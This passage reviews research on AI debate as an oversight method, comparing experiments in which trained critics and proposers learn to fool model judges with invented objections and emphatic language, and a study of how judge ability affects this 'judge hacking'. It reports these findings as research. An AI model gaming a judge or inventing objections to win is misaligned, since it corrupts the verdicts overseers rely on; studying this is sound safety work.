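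Any strict length limit may leave an honest critic too little room to explain a subtle error, such as a flaw in a scientific experiment's design. The limit also restrains the critic without removing its reason to mislead. Even at 150 words, the critic used more emphatic language and sometimes dominated the debate, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The researchers tested nothing between 150 words and no limit. They think judge hacking is probably the default result of debate training unless something restricts the players.

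### Weaker judges and stubborn ones

Another experiment used a weaker judge, with its private reasoning turned off and its written verdict limited to fewer than 50 words. The baseline proposer learned to fool this judge sooner than the standard one. Adding a critic helped, but the critic could also easily mislead this judge, and it made up many of its objections. When the proposer could reply to the critique, the MCC was more stable and accuracy rose almost to the level of the standard judge with a critic and no reply.

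Rebuttals had added little in the experiments without training, including those of Elasky and colleagues, and they added nothing here with the standard judge. They may matter mainly when a critic has learned to bluff and the judge can't detect the bluffing on its own. The proposer also used its reply to attack the critic in emphatic language, so the improvement didn't come from a more reasonable exchange.

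Debate worked without cooperative instructions. When the researchers told the proposer to give wrong answers, it soon learned to ignore the instruction because solving the problem earned more reward. Accuracy peaked at a similar level even when they also told the critic paired with the weakened judge to mislead, although the judge's verdicts became less reliable. This is a mild test of misalignment, since a model may drop an instruction much more readily than a goal it acquired in training.

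In a further test, the researchers froze the proposer's model and trained the critic using the true answers. The critic learned to do well when its task was to say whether a solution was correct, but improved only slowly when its task was to bring the judge to the correct verdict. The difficulty therefore seems to have been in convincing the judge, which may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from or too unlikely to change its initial judgment.

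### Two experiments with different results

In concurrent work that Kenton, Janzer and colleagues discuss, Wells and colleagues (2026) used a similar design but got a less reassuring result. The proposer's answers became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with baseless objections, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

Answers could improve while the judge got worse because training depends on which answers earn more reward than others, not on how many the judge accepts. Suppose a critic has made the judge so suspicious that it accepts only 10% of correct solutions and 2% of wrong ones. Its verdicts would be a poor guide to which solutions to trust, but correct solutions would still earn five times as much reward on average, so the proposer would still have an incentive to solve the problem. That incentive disappears once the judge rejects everything, as nearly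 happened in Kenton, Janzer and colleagues' runs without a word limit.

Gould and colleagues, at the research group Arcadia Alignment, studied the critic's contribution in 2026 without training any model. They used *best-of-n* selection, in which a model writes several answers and the one the judge scores highest counts as its answer. Raising $n$ imitates stronger training. With a pool of $N$ answers ranked from the lowest score (1) to the highest ($N$), the chance of choosing the answer with rank $k$ is

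$$\left(\frac{k}{N}\right)^n-\left(\frac{k-1}{N}\right)^n$$

The researchers collected 50 solutions per question, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals of each critique. They could then strengthen each player separately, by choosing the critiques that lowered the judge's score most and the solutions that did best against them. In a pool of 50, the top answer has a 2% chance of selection when the number of answers sampled, $n$, is 1 and an 18% chance when $n=10$.

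The main debater was Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its reasoning turned off, and the questions were programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. On the programming problems, choosing solutions by the judge's score alone yielded solutions that were more convincing but less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this, but choosing the strongest critiques instead of ordinary ones made almost no further difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks.

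A follow-up comment under the post reports that averaging the judge's scores over many ordinary critiques improved accuracy considerably, while selecting the harshest critiques helped little, except on programming problems with rebuttals. This suggests that much of the benefit of extra critiques came from making the score less noisy rather than from harsher criticism.

That seems to conflict with Google DeepMind's result that preliminary debates with a frozen critic did no better than the baseline. But the experiments differ in many ways, so several explanations are possible.

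| | Kenton, Janzer and colleagues | Wells and colleagues | Arcadia Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Hard mathematics | Easier mathematics | Programs, grid puzzles, formal proofs |
| Debaters | Gemini 2.5 Flash class | Qwen3-30B | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
| Main judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.6-35B, one-word verdicts |
| Source of improvement | Training | Training | Selection from samples |
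| Critic's length | 50 to 150 words | Up to 768 tokens | One to three paragraphs |
| Effect of a stronger critic | Judge stays reliable for longer | Judge rejects correct answers | Almost none |

To explain the difference, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues emphasize the difficulty of the task. The model that Wells and colleagues trained could already solve most of its problems, so they limited the length of its reasoning to give it room to improve. A critic that seldom meets a wrong solution has few real errors to find and may learn to invent them. Length is another plausible cause, since 768 tokens is nearly 600 words, about four times the highest limit in the Google DeepMind runs. When those runs had no limit, their critic also overwhelmed the judge. Both groups may therefore have observed the same tendency, but only one restrained it. Chance could also explain some of the difference, because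 Wells and colleagues ran each protocol only once.

The null result from Arcadia Alignment probably reflects how little pressure selection can apply. Selection can only choose among answers the model already writes. If one answer in a thousand fools the judge, a pool of 50 has about a 5% chance of containing one, whereas training could make such answers common over many rounds. Selection also can't carry a trick from one question to the next. A fixed critic may be enough against ordinary mistakes, and a critic that keeps learning may be needed only when the proposer starts adapting to the fixed one. The researchers suggest something similar. Their first study used only 28 questions, too few to rule out a small benefit from stronger critics.

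### What sets the speed of judge hacking

How quickly debaters learn to hack the judge might depend mainly on the judge's own ability or on the gap between judge and debater. If the gap matters more, every improvement in the debaters makes the same judge less safe, whereas a good judge might remain useful for longer if its own ability matters more.

*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026) tried to separate the two. Wang trained models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on school arithmetic problems, using the verdicts of eight judges with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, without a critic. To measure a judge's ability, Wang estimated how often it scored a correct answer above a wrong one. The gap compares this rate with the trained model's accuracy, and is larger when the judge is further ahead.

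A judge starts out accepting some wrong answers, so Wang counts only the increase. If $\mathrm{FPR}_0$ is the share of wrong answers the judge accepts before training and $\mathrm{FPR}$ the share it accepts later, the fooled fraction is

$$h=\frac{\mathrm{FPR}-\mathrm{FPR}_0}{1-\mathrm{FPR}_0}$$

This is 0 at the start and 1 when the judge accepts every wrong answer. Wang planned two comparisons in advance, each between a judge with a larger lead over the model and one with a smaller lead.

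| Comparison | Model in training | Judge | Judge's lead | Steps until $h$ reaches 0.3 | Later value of $h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 2.40 | 17 | 0.82 |
| First | 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 1.49 | 45 | 0.41 |
| Second | 0.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 1.5 billion | 1.76 | 14 | 0.98 |
| Second | 1.5 billion | Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 0.99 | 23 | 0.65 |

In both comparisons, the judge with the larger lead over the model it faced was misled sooner and accepted more wrong answers in the end. The better judge resisted longer, even though it faced a better model. If the size of the lead determined how long a judge could resist, the judge with the larger lead should have resisted at least as long.

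Across all 12 combinations of judge and model, more capable judges ended up less deeply fooled (rank correlation −0.69, with an interval from −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between the judge's ability and speed was weaker and could be due to chance. Wang concludes that 12 combinations are too few to separate the two explanations formally. A judge's size alone does not reliably predict its resistance. Among judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters, the later value of $h$ was 0.37 for Qwen, 0.67 for Llama and 0.85 for OLMo when the smaller model was in training.

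The study provides little evidence about judges that are weaker than the models they judge, which is the case that matters most for debate. Only one judge was smaller than the model it judged, and it solved the problems about as well. The weakened judge at Google DeepMind doesn't settle the question, because weakening a judge both lowers its ability and widens the gap between it and the model it judges. Wang, the only author, had the AI model Claude Opus 5.5 write the code, run the experiments and draft the paper, so independent replication would be especially valuable. For now, the results are a reason to test a judge directly before training, instead of assuming it is safe because it is larger than the model it will judge.

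### Human judges and questions without checkable answers

None of these experiments trained debaters on live human verdicts. The main obstacle is the number of verdicts training requires. Even Wang's small training runs needed 64 per step for at least 150 steps, or at least 9,600 in total. If each verdict took 11 minutes, the average session length in the COVID-19 debates, one run would take at least 1,760 hours of judging, before any repetition or comparison.

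A cheaper experiment would follow the design of Wen and colleagues: train debaters against a model judge, then show people debates from before and after training. If people judged the later debates less accurately, that would suggest that tricks that work on models also work on people. The result is hard to predict. Wen and colleagues found that tricks learned against stand-ins for people also worked on people, but those stand-ins imitated people closely. In Wang's study, wrong answers that had fooled the two larger Qwen judges only partly fooled a Llama judge, and those that had fooled the smallest Qwen judge hardly fooled the Llama judge at all. People might see through text written to persuade a model judge and still believe a confident critic who is wrong.

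The other large gap is questions without checkable answers. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters on questions about stories, but these also had known answers. A critic in mathematics can point to a false line, but judges may find it much harder to tell a merely persuasive objection from a sound one when the question is whether a research plan is promising or a summary is fair. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues expect different results on such tasks. Their measure of success counted only final answers, so a correct answer scored the same whether the reasoning behind it was good or bad.

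Judge hacking would also be harder to notice on these questions, because neither accuracy nor the MCC can be calculated without correct answers. Kenton and colleagues suggest training smaller models against a smaller judge and using a more powerful model judge's verdicts in place of correct answers. This could reveal tricks that fool only the smaller judge. But judges from different companies often make the same mistakes, and an argument that fooled both judges would look like progress.
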